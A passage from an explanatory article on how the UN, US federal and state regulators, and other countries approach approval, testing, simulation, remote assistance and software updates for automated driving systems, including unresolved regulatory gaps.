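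Those scores are useful, but crashes are so rare that most of the moments such an indicator flags will be harmless. An ADS may also fail in ways neither indicator detects, such as passing a stopped school bus or blocking an ambulance.

The UN approach addresses frequency through monitoring, which exposes the public to the vehicles being monitored. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but said in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the "true test" would come from operational experience.

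### The United States

The US helped write the global regulation, but its adoption did not change US law. Each participating country is expected to begin adopting some or all of the regulation into its own rules, and a country that decides it can't must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In January 2026, NHTSA asked the public whether the draft's tests were feasible, whether the draft conflicted with US standards, and how it would affect innovation.

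NHTSA has so far preferred voluntary measures. In January 2025 it proposed AV STEP, a voluntary national programme for reviewing and overseeing automated vehicles, but withdrew the proposal in June 2026. It has since planned a performance assessment for automated driving systems, and a consortium formed in July 2026 aims to support performance standards.

On 31 July 2026 NHTSA also began collecting comments for new voluntary guidance. Possible chapters on emergency responders, work zones, remote assistance and a car's behaviour after a crash correspond to failures seen on public roads. Others cover safety cases, safety management and advanced testing methods, much like the UN rules. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027 and may be extended, so the guidance probably won't be finished soon.

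In the meantime, the rules for autonomous cars vary by state. Understanding Robots reports that California required a safety driver in every Tesla robotaxi, while Tesla began running some without one in Austin in January 2026. The public can't judge the cars' safety from either state's choice, because California's safety drivers hide some failures, and calculating a crash rate for Texas would require Tesla's driverless mileage.

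The US therefore relies heavily on manufacturers' judgement before release and on investigations and recalls afterwards. Under the UN rules, manufacturers also produce most of the evidence, but someone else examines it before release, at least where a country requires approval. A good assessor might catch a missing test. Under either system, a trigger that neither the manufacturer nor any assessor imagined goes unassessed until a car encounters it.

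### What regulators have not settled

Work on a second phase of the UN rules began within months of the vote. In September 2026 the UK listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that had no matching assessment method, and assessments that had no matching requirement. It asked whether to align, simplify or remove the section on assessment, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The European Commission's list of unfinished work included how to test whether a safety case is suitable, which is a large gap because the approach depends on the safety case.

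The standard for simulators is also incomplete. A workshop discussed letting manufacturers replace physical tests with virtual ones across UN vehicle rules, with the ADS regulation as one model. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues. A safety margin could be simple. In the cut-in example, real conditions raised the gap the car needed from 13.3 m to as much as 18 m, so an authority might accept simulated passes only for gaps well above 18 m. The authority would need measurements from a real car to choose the margin.

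GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* records that the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of road users, and that some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour.

Remote assistance is a more pressing gap. The UK suggested possible new requirements for how an ADS should perform when it doesn't get the remote support it expects. Testing this could have revealed the queue of stopped robotaxis in the hypothetical power cut, but not the remote assistant's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

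In its paper, Japan noted two problems with end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions: their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the cause of an accident is hard to find. Both matter for testing away from public roads, because engineers who can't reproduce a failure can't easily show that they have fixed it.

Software updates may cause the most trouble. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed regulating AI through a company's procedures for data, testing and changes, partly so that manufacturers wouldn't need a new approval for each model update, which would be impractical if they updated weekly. But Waymo's school-bus fault came from an update, and under this proposal the company's own tests would have been the main chance to catch it before the cars returned to the road.
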